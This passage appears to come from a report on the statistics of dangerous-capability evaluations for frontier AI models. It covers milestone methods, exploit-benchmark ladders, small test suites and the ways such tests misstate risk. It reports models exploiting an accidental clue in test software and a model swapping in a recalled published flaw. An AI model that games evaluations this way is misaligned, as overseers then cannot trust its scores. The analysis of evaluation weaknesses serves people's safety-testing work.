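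But AI can raise that total without completing an attack by itself. In these estimates, all four quantities contributed to the increase in risk and none dominated, though the researchers consider the estimates too uncertain to base decisions on. A model that only writes convincing fraudulent emails could let more people attempt an attack, even if they had to do the remaining steps themselves.

The commenter's 90% example has the same weakness. It describes an AI working alone, but if a person can supply the missing tenth, 90% may be enough. Harm then depends on whether the person and the model can complete the task together.

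Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before releasing Claude Mythos Preview. PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons had up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point scale and 18 "critical-failure gates". Failing any one gate would guarantee that the whole procedure failed, even if the protocol earned most of the points.

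Participants using Mythos Preview failed an average of 4.3 gates, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody in either group wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic's threshold for notable capability was an average of fewer than 1.8 failures, so reaching it didn't require a complete protocol.

The average number of failed gates could show progress that a count of complete protocols misses. As a rough calculation, if the 18 gates were equally hard and independent, an average of 6.6 failures would imply about a 1 in 3,700 chance of passing them all. The chance would be about 1 in 140 at 4.3 failures and 15% at 1.8. The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 failures would therefore mean a 27-fold increase in the chance of complete success, which nobody could detect by comparing no successes among 12 people with no successes among 10.

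The assumption that the gates are equal and independent is doubtful, though. The best protocol in each group failed two gates. If everyone failed the same two, participants could keep improving on the other 16 without getting any closer to a working procedure. The average also didn't improve steadily between models. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 failed an average of 5.6 gates, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, although it had four days to finish instead of three. Anthropic also notes that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out in a laboratory, so passing every gate would not be enough to cause harm.

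### Partial scores and completed tasks

Much of the data comparing partial scores with complete success comes from tests of ordinary computer work. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks, such as filing an expenses claim using several websites and documents, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the partial credit and completed 20.6% of the tasks.

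The formula for independent steps does not reliably convert a partial score into a completion rate. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints independently 54.8% of the time would complete fewer than one task in ten million. The real agent completed far more because its successes were concentrated in some tasks. On the longest tasks, completion fell towards zero even though partial scores stayed high.

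*FACET* (2026) reports results for agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. The agents satisfied 89.4% of the individual checks but fully completed only 20.9% of the tasks. That completion rate is almost the same as in the other test, where the partial score was 55%. A tester therefore has to learn separately for each test what completion rate a given partial score corresponds to.

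Agents can also earn partial credit after they can no longer complete the task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine leading models on 69 programming tasks in which each step builds on the code from earlier steps. Between the first and last fifths of a task, the share of steps passed fell from 40.7% to 27.8%, while the share of runs still on track fell from 34.9% to 9.0%. About two-thirds of the steps passed in the last fifth therefore came from runs that had already gone off track. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), only 192 of 1,145 runs passed, but the partial score also often kept rising in runs that failed.

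If the final goal depends on every earlier step, a tester who wants to forecast complete success should count the steps an agent gets right before its first failure rather than the total passed, because the total can rise for reasons unrelated to finishing.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a smooth score to make the kind of forecast Wei had asked for. They tested six methods against the known results of 38 models and chose one that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its test score from that rating. Elo ratings, also used in chess, come from head-to-head comparisons, here judged by people. They predicted that at the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and that agents without specialised tuning would solve 54%. They made forecasts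 for a hacking test and an AI research test in the same way.

This shows how a smooth score can help forecast a pass/fail one, but an Elo rating measures general ability, not partial progress on the task in question. The forecast is also an average over many problems, some of which existing models already solve, so a developer can't use it to predict when a model will first complete a particular attack that every model so far has failed.

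### Capability ladders

A capability ladder divides a dangerous task into ordered stages, or rungs, that testers can check separately. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the AI Security Institute's network attack, which has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, has 16 rungs for each flaw.

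*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) sorts its 16 flags into five tiers. Two flags are for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the flaw, four for gaining some control over memory inside a protected area called the sandbox, five for accessing memory outside it, and two for taking over the program. An automatic check tests what the submitted code does before awarding each flag, and a model can't earn one by claiming success. The code must pass three rounds with different random values, so an attack that works only some of the time may get no credit.

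The table shows how many of the 41 flaws earned each model at least one flag in each tier. The last column counts only the top rung, running code of the attacker's choice. Each model had three runs per flaw, and a flag from any run counts.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
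| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

A pass/fail test would have given each of the first four models a zero. The ladder separates Haiku 4.5, which could rarely trigger a flaw, from the three that often got as far as the sandbox. But how models rank on the lower rungs doesn't reliably predict how they rank on the higher ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on more flaws than GPT-5.5, but only GPT-5.5 ever got outside it.

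Nor would the first four models' results have given a good forecast for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox in 41 cases between them, and got outside it in 2, or about 5%. Mythos Preview did so in 21 cases out of 35, or 60%. A tester who had seen only the other models would have known exactly where they were getting stuck, but not that another model would usually get through. (Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no boundary inside the ladder, but they are describing the 21 flaws on which it had already got past the sandbox.)

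These models come from different developers, and some are contemporaries, so the table isn't a clean record of progress over time. It does show how a ladder can help locate the difference between models. Here a large part of the difference at the top lies in one step. If the rungs below the sandbox had all improved a little and the sandbox step hardly at all, multiplying success rates might have explained the difference.

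The scoring rules affect how steady a ladder's average looks. Flags accumulate during a run, so a model keeps credit for a skill it showed once. Lee and Brumley chose this rule so that models could develop the parts of an attack separately. A model can therefore earn many flags without being able to combine those parts into an attack, and only reaching the top rung proves that it can.

A model that takes full control scores 16 out of 16 flags, according to the scoring notes in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Averaging the scores hides how many attacks were finished. A model that takes full control on half the flaws and only reaches the faulty code on the rest averages 9 flags, as does a model that earns 9 flags every time and never takes control. Testers who publish the average should also publish the number of complete successes.

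The steps also differ in difficulty. The test gives models the software patch that fixed each flaw, so they can reach the faulty code mostly by reading the patch, and nearly every model does. Gaining an early flag therefore means much less than gaining one at the sandbox, although both add the same amount to the average.

### Multiplying success rates across milestones

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more direct way to get from partial progress to complete success in 2024. Their milestone method estimates the chance that one particular model completes a task, even if it has never done so. The tester divides the task into n ordered milestones and multiplies their success rates:

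P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance that the agent passes a milestone once it has passed the one before. To measure it, the tester starts the agent at that point in the task, with the earlier work already done. The earlier work can come from a solution written by a person or from a saved state of one of the agent's own successful runs.

The method needs far fewer attempts than running the whole task. Suppose a task has five milestones and the agent passes each one 20% of the time. It completes the task about once in 3,000 attempts, so 500 full runs would probably produce no successes. If the tester instead makes 100 attempts at each milestone, the final estimate will typically be within about 45% of the true value, which is close enough to distinguish 1 in 3,000 from 1 in 300.

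Unlike the p^L formula, the calculation doesn't require equal success rates. It also allows success at one milestone to depend on having passed the previous one. But it assumes that the agent can finish only by passing every milestone in the given order.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked the method on ten tasks where complete success was common enough to measure directly. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a set of problems for AI assistants, and involved running code or solving logic and mathematics questions. The researchers picked tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should favour the method. The agents used GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 Turbo for easier tasks. The researchers ran each task 100 times in full and took 100 samples per milestone.

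They graded the full runs in two ways. In the first, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer for every milestone in the right order. Under this rule, the milestone estimates agreed well with the actual success rates, and only one of the ten tasks fell outside its 97.5% interval. Even a perfect method would have about a one in five chance of at least one such miss.

The researchers then counted a run as successful whenever its final answer was correct, regardless of how the agent reached it. With this criterion, the actual success rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. The agents had found routes that the milestones didn't include. If an agent completes a task 10% of the time by the expected route and another 15% by other routes, even a perfect measurement of the milestones gives 10% instead of 25%.

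This error is a serious problem for safety tests because it makes a model look less dangerous than it is, and an attacker cares only about the outcome. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow on more complex tasks. Someone repairing a large program, for example, can often start with any of several faults, so a fixed order will exclude some good solutions.

The experiment also had only 100 full runs, so the researchers couldn't check success rates much below 1%, where testers most need an estimate. Good agreement at 20% or 50% doesn't guarantee good agreement at 1 in 10,000, because the errors at each milestone multiply along with the success rates.

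*OSWorld 2.0* avoids the problem of order by checking only the computer's final state, so an agent can satisfy the checkpoints by any route. But these checks don't provide the conditional success rates required for the milestone calculation, so there is no formula for converting the partial score into a probability of completion.

*FeatureArc* (2026) found a similar gap between the two ways of grading in more recent coding agents, which had to build a software feature through a series of requests. Of the 273 runs that passed the last stage, 69 did not pass the whole chain, so grading only the last stage counted about a third more successes. *FeatureArc* treats the higher figure as an overstatement because a customer wants every part of the feature to work, but the higher figure may be the right one for an attack.

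### Starting from a prepared state

The prepared starting points can cause errors in the other direction. In *FeatureArc*, agents passed the first stage, which starts from clean code, in 62.7% of runs. If they passed every stage at that rate, and the stages were independent, they would complete about 10% of five-stage tasks. They completed only 1.5% of tasks with five or more stages. Tasks with more stages may be harder throughout, but the agents also had to build on their own earlier code, including any mistakes.

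An agent that starts each milestone from a person's clean solution never has to work from its own earlier mistakes, so its measured success rates may be too high. *CyScenarioBench*, a hacking test from the AI evaluation company Irregular, addresses the same weakness. Irregular reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to carry them out in sequence or recover from their own errors. It concludes that testing tasks separately underestimates the risk. But if separate tests miss these failures, they should make a model look more capable than it is, and so overestimate the risk.

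Højmark and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal much of this bias, because they started each milestone from states that the agent itself had reached in successful runs. This is better when possible, but if no run has passed an early milestone, testers have to prepare the starting states for later milestones themselves.

### When an expert chooses the next step

The Google DeepMind researchers proposed another method, expert best-of-N, for cases where the agent can't get through even the milestones. At each step the model produces N possible actions, and the tester sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that looks likely to help. If the expert picks number i at a given step, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

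1 / (i(i + 1))

The first action on the list gets a factor of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. Over an endless list these factors add up to 1, so they would be reasonable probabilities if exactly one action on the list could be right, but often several could be. If every action the model suggests is good, the expert always picks the first, and the factor should be 1. The method still halves the estimate at every step, so after ten steps it gives such a model a success rate of about 1 in 1,000.

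The correct factor is p/q, where p is the probability that the model would take the action by itself and q is the probability under the expert's guidance. This factor comes from importance sampling, the kind of reweighting that Angell and colleagues used for rare harmful answers. Højmark and colleagues found that expert best-of-N estimates had little relation to the actual success rates and were too low on every task. They considered the method unreliable for safety decisions.

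The estimate can be poor even with the correct factor. If the guidance rarely leads to a route that the model would often take unaided, the few samples that do follow it get very large weights, and the estimate can vary widely or collapse. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. The guided attempts can still help find abilities that ordinary attempts don't reveal, as long as nobody reads the resulting number as a probability.

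### What a failed attempt erases

Both methods estimate the chance that one attempt completes the task, but attackers can try many times. How much retrying helps them depends on what they lose when they fail. An intruder who has stolen a password can keep using it after a later step goes wrong, unless someone notices and changes it. In other cases, the attacker has to start over after one mistake.

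Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what this means for a test in which the agent fails every attempt at every milestone. They call such a record a clean sheet. Suppose a task has k milestones, each with success rate p, and the agent makes B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. When B is large and complete success is still rare, the chance of completing the task is about

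B × p^k, if every failure sends the agent back to the start

(B × p)^k / k!, if the agent keeps all its progress

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk if the agent needs four successes in a row, but multiplies it by 16 if the successes can come at any time.

The main example comes from Google DeepMind's 2024 tests, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each attempted a four-milestone task called "Implement paper" and failed all ten attempts at every milestone. The question is how many attempts an agent could make in actual use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

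Like a score of zero, forty failures can't rule out a low success rate. At 97.5% confidence, the rate could be as high as 8.8% at every milestone. An agent with that rate would pass all four milestones in a row about once in 16,600 tries.

| What a failure does | Attempts for which the record supports a risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| Sends the agent back to the start | 169 |
| Costs only the attempt itself | 10 |

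(A computer-assisted proof raises the first figure to 185.) At a success rate of 8.8% per milestone, an agent that keeps its progress would have a better than 99.9% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. The same test record and number of attempts can therefore mean a 1% risk or near-certain success, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress.

More testing can compensate, but far more is needed when the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues considered an agent that makes a million attempts at a four-milestone task, and calculated how many failures testers would need to observe to limit the chance of completion to 1 in 10,000. They would need about 1,200 if each failure erases all progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps it.

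Many real tasks fall in between, with only some points where a later failure can't erase the agent's progress. For these tasks, the researchers show that testers should concentrate on the longest stretches between such points. An agent with many attempts will almost certainly get through the short stretches eventually, so failures there add little evidence.

All these figures depend on an assumption that the test doesn't check, which the researchers call the transport assumption. Under this assumption, the success rate measured from a prepared starting state is at least as high as the agent's success rate at the same milestone in actual use, whatever has happened up to that point.

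The assumption can fail if attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose a task has two milestones, and in 10% of cases the agent chooses an approach that works for both. In the rest it chooses one that works for neither, and it never changes its approach. Testing each milestone from a fresh start gives a success rate of 10%, so multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 1% for the whole task. But the agent actually completes the task 10% of the time, because whenever it passes the first milestone it also passes the second.

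The assumption also fails if the agent learns from its earlier attempts, or if the prepared state is harder to work from than one the agent would reach by itself. The calculation also requires that there be no way around the milestones, but Højmark and colleagues' agents often found one, even on tasks chosen for having a fixed order.

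## How much error comes from having few test items?

A model would score somewhat differently on another set of equally difficult test items. With only a few dozen items, the difference can be as large as an apparent jump in capability.

Test suites are often small because good items are expensive. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) mention a contract-reading test whose 510 labelled documents cost an estimated $2 million. They report that tests of advanced skills increasingly have only tens or hundreds of items.

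The table gives the number of items in test suites for hacking, biology and AI research, several of them from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last column is the 95% margin of error for a model that passes about half the items, if each item is one independent pass/fail attempt.

| Suite | Area | Items | Margin (points) | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's simulated networks | Hacking | 2 | ±49 | Epoch AI |
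| OpenAI's simulated networks | Hacking | 15 | ±26 | Epoch AI |
| CVE-Bench, OpenAI's version | Hacking | 34 | ±18 | Epoch AI |
| Cybench | Hacking | 40 | ±16 | Epoch AI |
| ExploitBench | Hacking | 41 | ±16 | OpenAI |
| SEC-bench Pro | Hacking | 183 | ±7 | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | Hacking | 869 | ±3 | Anthropic |
| CyberGym | Hacking | 1,507 | ±3 | Epoch AI |
| Long virology tasks | Biology | 2 | ±49 | Anthropic |
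| ReproBAIT (rebuilding published biology models) | Biology | 6 | ±38 | OpenAI |
| DNA screening evasion | Biology | 10 | ±31 | Anthropic |
| TroubleshootingBench (faulty lab protocols) | Biology | 156 | ±8 | OpenAI |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | AI research | 75 | ±12 | Bowyer and colleagues |

Some of these suites, including the institute's networks and the virology tasks, give partial credit, so the pass/fail margin of error is only approximate for them. For ExploitGym, Epoch AI lists 898 items and Anthropic lists 869.

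Even a large suite can stop being useful. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym, the largest suite in the table, and OpenAI has dropped CVE-Bench, because leading models had nearly reached the maximum score. Anthropic has also stopped running its older automated tests of AI research, and recent models beat the best human results on many of them. METR's hands-on testing of Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic consisted of one open-ended research task, one contest in training a small language model quickly, and one set of arguments to assess. METR relied mainly on other evidence, such as an interview with an Anthropic employee.

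### The error in a single score

Count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. If the success rate over all the items that testers might have used is p, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent results has a variance n times smaller, so its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model passes 20 of 40 items, its score of 50% has a standard error of 7.9 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from 34.5% to 65.5%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

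The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, doesn't use this approximation. For 20 passes on 40 items, its lower end is the success rate that would produce 20 or more passes 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate that would produce 20 or fewer 2.5% of the time. This interval runs from 34% to 66%.

### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title), under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. It also uses the observed score in place of the unknown p. Both steps can be very inaccurate when there are few items.

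Bowyer and colleagues measured the error from having few items by simulating tests with known success rates. They drew 100 rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, that works out to about 77% for ten items and 50% for three.

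With very few items, most of the misses come from models that pass everything or nothing. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where s is the observed score, n the number of items and z is 1.96. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After k passes in n items, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it.

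| Method | 20 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 35–65% | 88–102% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 35–65% | 83–99% | 91–100% |
| Bayesian | 35–65% | 83–98% | 91–100% |
| Exact | 34–66% | 83–99% | 91–100% |

When a model answers 20 of 40 items correctly, the choice of method for calculating the confidence interval hardly matters. But the usual interval is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Hazardous-capability scores are often near these extremes because new test suites start out too hard and old ones become too easy. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary.

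They also found that the bootstrap, a popular alternative, performs poorly. It draws new samples at random from the observed results and measures how much their average varies. If every observed result is a pass, every new sample will be too, so this interval also has zero width. Anthropic uses bootstrap intervals for its DNA test, where every model it compared got full marks on two criteria. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one of ten pathogens, which gives an exact interval of 0.3% to 45%.

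### How large must a difference be?

To compare two models on separate sets of n items, add their variances:

SE of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The true difference between two models' scores has to be about 2.8 standard errors for a test to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. With 40 items per model, that is roughly 30 percentage points, such as 35% against 65%. With 100 items it is 19 points, with 400 it is 10, and with CyberGym's 1,507 it is 5. If a model's true score on a 40-item test is 5%, its successor's has to be about 28% to give the same chance of a significant result.

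Testing both models on the same items reduces the error, because an item that both pass or both fail adds nothing to the difference. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls by about 29%, and the detectable difference on 40 items drops from about 30 points to 22. In the best case, the stronger model passes every item the weaker one passes, plus some others. Six extra passes are then enough for significance, because if the models were equally capable, six items on which they differed would all favor the same model only 3% of the time. A true difference of 19 points gives an 80% chance of at least six extra passes.

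The same reasoning applies to the ExploitBench results described earlier, in which GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox on two flaws and Claude Opus 4.7 on none. If two models were equally capable and only one of them succeeded on each of two flaws, it would be the same model both times in half of cases. The result is therefore almost no evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at this step.

Outsiders can make a paired comparison only if they have each model's result on each item, but developers often publish just the average. For ExploitBench, however, the full records of most models' runs are public, according to Epoch AI.

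Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons. With few items, every non-Bayesian interval they tried missed the true difference too often. Their Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is better. Suppose one model passes 20 of 40 items and another passes 26 of a different 40. The usual interval for the difference runs from −6 to +36 points, so the gain isn't significant. But the Bayesian calculation gives a 91% probability that the second model is better. A tester who reported only "no significant improvement" would be correct, but would leave out fairly strong evidence of improvement.

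### Why more attempts can't replace more items

Testers often make several attempts at each item, which increases the number of results without adding items. To see how much this helps, split the variance into two parts. Let B be the variance of the success rate between items, and W the average variance between attempts at the same item. With n items and m attempts at each,

SE² = B/n + W/(n × m)

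More attempts per item shrink only the part of the variance that contains W, the average variance between attempts at the same item. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half the items and 10% on the rest. Then B, the variance of success rates across items, is 0.16, and W is 0.09.

| Items | Attempts per item | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.9 |
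| 40 | 5 | 200 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |

Making a hundred attempts per item reduces the error by only a fifth. Two hundred attempts spread over 200 items give a better estimate than 4,000 attempts on 40 items.

Real agents can show a similar pattern. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks in simulated email, calendar, chat and document services. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each of the 20 tasks that measured ordinary success five times, and succeeded in 63% of the 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 9 points. Li and colleagues instead resampled whole tasks and got an interval from 42% to 82%, which is about as wide as it would have been with one attempt per task.

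This is because most tasks were either well within the model's ability or beyond it. Of all 44 tasks, including 24 safety tests, the model passed half in at least 60% of its attempts. It never passed another 36% of the tasks, and the remaining 14% were in between.

Variation between attempts matters more for weaker agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of 12 set-ups, or 60,000 attempts in all. Within a set-up, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Removing the deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words didn't help. Scores in one set-up without it still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, because of small rounding differences and other variation in how computers run these models. Attempts at the same task usually diverged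 within the first few per cent of the text and then followed different strategies.

These figures allow a rough estimate of B and W. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% in one set-up, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That implies that about half the variance in its results came from attempts and half from differences between tasks. For the stronger Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, only about a quarter came from attempts. (Ten runs give only an approximate standard deviation.)

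On a 40-item test with a similar mix of tasks, DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation between runs would be about 5 points. Two runs of the same agent on the same items would differ by more than 10 points nearly one time in five. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and choosing the number of runs based on the size of the difference testers want to detect.

They also compare the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in five attempts with the share it solves every time, which were 52.9% and 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview. A single run doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks, so repeating attempts is useful even when it barely improves the estimate of the average. More attempts are also the right choice when testers care about a particular task, for example when they want to know whether a model can ever complete a certain attack.

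Developers' headline numbers can obscure how many test items they are based on. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took full control in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, or 54%. Those runs cover 41 flaws, with ten runs on each, and half of the runs used automatic prompts to keep trying. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points if all the runs were independent, and about 15 if the model always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others. The true margin lies between the two. One of Anthropic's biology tests consists of eight attempts at a single RNA design problem. The results show how consistently a model solves that problem, but provide very little evidence about how it would do on others.

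### Items that resemble each other

The formulas above count every item as new evidence, but many suites contain groups of related items. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about 52 laboratory protocols, with three questions on each. A model that understands a protocol will probably do well on all three. If there are m questions per group and the correlation between them is ρ, the test is worth about

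n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the 156 questions to the equivalent of 98, and a correlation of 1 would reduce them to 52.

Astra scored 48.4% on this test. The margin of error is about 8 points if the test has 156 independent questions and about 14 points if it has 52. OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4% is outside the margin of error with 156 questions but within it with 52. The threshold also has sampling error, because it is the 80th percentile of only 12 human experts. There is a 7% chance that all 12 scored below the true 80th percentile of the group they came from.

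Some tests draw their many items from far fewer groups. OpenAI's test of DNA design has 550 tasks but only 11 proteins, and its coronavirus test pairs three viruses with receptors from 35 mammals. A result on three viruses may not hold for a fourth, however many receptors the test includes.

Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard statistical correction for groups also produces intervals that are too narrow when the test is small. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every test size.

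### False jumps from checking many suites

Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the previous one, and testers compare the two on 15 suites, about the number in Epoch AI's review of hacking tests. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one suite shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. If each suite has 40 items and both models score around 50%, the largest of the 15 gains will average about 19 points. A report that mentioned only that suite would wrongly suggest a jump in capability.

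Developers now track many tests. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1. If two models were equally capable, chance alone would produce about 11 differences significant at the 5% level across that many benchmarks.

The standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence when making more comparisons. Li and colleagues compared six models in pairs on three measures, which makes 45 comparisons. The largest gap in task success was 24 points, between Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If the two models were equally capable, the chance of a gap at least that large would be 0.6%, which would be convincing for a single comparison. With 45 comparisons, that chance has to be about 0.1% or lower for the strongest result, and no result met this threshold.

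This remedy makes real jumps harder to detect. Correcting for 15 suites raises the detectable difference on 40 separate items from about 30 points to 39. A better approach is to retest both models on new items from the suite that showed a suspicious gain in the first round. A gain that came from luck will usually shrink or disappear, and the retest needs no correction because it involves only one comparison.

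### Real jumps that small suites miss

A small test can also hide a large improvement. If the success rate rises from 40% to 55% from one model to the next, testers who give each model a separate set of 40 items will find a significant difference only about 27% of the time. A rise from 5% to 15% triples the success rate, but the typical result would be 2 passes out of 40 for the first model and 6 for the second. Two equally capable models would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so testers could easily dismiss it as noise.

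Wide intervals also make the shape of progress uncertain. Suppose four successive models have true success rates of 20%, 35%, 50% and 65%, a gain of 15 points each time. With 40 separate items per model, each measured gain has a standard error of about 11 points. One step could easily appear as no progress and the next as a gain of 30 points. Testers need more precision to tell a steady climb from a sudden one than to establish that the last model is better than the first.

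Combining suites reduces the noise. Fifteen suites of 40 items have 600 items, enough to detect an average gain of about 8 points. The combined score works well for measuring broad progress, but a 30-point jump in only one suite would raise the average by just 2 points. It therefore can't replace the results for particular hazardous skills.

Anthropic estimates the uncertainty in its capability index by refitting it 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. A simple average recomputed this way varies only half as much as it would across new sets of benchmarks. Unless Anthropic adjusts for this, the real uncertainty may be about twice what the index's error bars show.

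### Precise scores from unrepresentative items

Every interval so far assumes the items are a fair sample of the tasks testers care about. If they aren't, the score is biased, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't reduce the bias.

Even in the largest suites, bias can exceed the sampling error. CyberGym and ExploitGym each have a margin of error of about 3 points. Epoch AI found that roughly 5% of CyberGym's tasks had descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimated that an attacker could run code of their choice through only 60% to 70% of its flaws, even with standard protections turned off. A score of 40% on ExploitGym therefore means that a model succeeded on 57% to 67% of the flaws where success was possible. Epoch AI adjusts for this, but a reader who saw only the raw score would underestimate the model.

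Jo and Wilson (2026) describe another source of bias in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. Most tests include each question in only one wording, although models can be sensitive to wording, layout and settings. One team usually writes the items in a similar style and runs them with the same software, so the resulting errors can all push scores in the same direction instead of averaging out over many items, as random errors would. They conclude that a score is an inference about ability that depends on assumptions about such effects, and that testers should state those assumptions.

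A small change in how testers run a test can alter a ranking. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology test, Claude Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59. The company doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and some of the change may be noise. An outsider who compared one model's old score with another's new one could still mistake the difference for progress.

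Accidental clues are another problem. In an OpenAI test covering 492 binding sites on 43 proteins, the model had to identify which molecules in sets of five would bind. The testers didn't tell the model that each set contained exactly one that would, but some unfinished versions of the model inferred this from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". This was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

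Astra scored 41 out of 41 on ExploitBench, which counts the best result from five attempts at each flaw. The exact 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 91% to 100%, but it doesn't account for Astra's possible familiarity with the flaws, which may have inflated the score. The flaws were already public, and OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about some of them in training. In one case, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

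OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%. The old and new scores may use different metrics, since the original test awards partial credit and OpenAI describes the new results in terms of complete code execution. The new flaws may also be harder. Sampling error on the original 41 flaws is much less likely to explain such a large gap between the old and new scores.

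## How does the computing budget of a test change what looks sudden?

Even a large, representative set of items gives a misleading score if the test stops models before they can finish. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has used limits from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt in its hacking tests. The limit affects both how capable a model looks and how fast models seem to improve.

### How a token limit creates a floor

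Suppose five successive models could all solve a task, but need 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5 million tokens to do it. With a limit of 8 million tokens, the first four always fail and the fifth always succeeds, so the improvement looks sudden. With a limit of 100 million, all five succeed, and the tester can see that the models improved steadily, each needing half as many tokens as the one before.

Testers can check whether the token limit is causing failures by recording how each failed attempt ended. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper, did this for six models that were told after each answer whether it was correct. On TerminalBench, where agents type commands into a computer terminal, 39% of failed attempts ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test with a higher limit, only about 1% did. The other failed attempts ended because the model kept submitting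 essentially the same answer. More tokens might have prevented some of the TerminalBench failures, but probably few of those on SWE-Bench Pro.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester can spend a total of B tokens on one long attempt or divide them among k shorter ones. If s(b) is the success rate of an attempt with b tokens, the formula for repeated independent attempts gives the chance of at least one success as

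1 − (1 − s(B/k))^k

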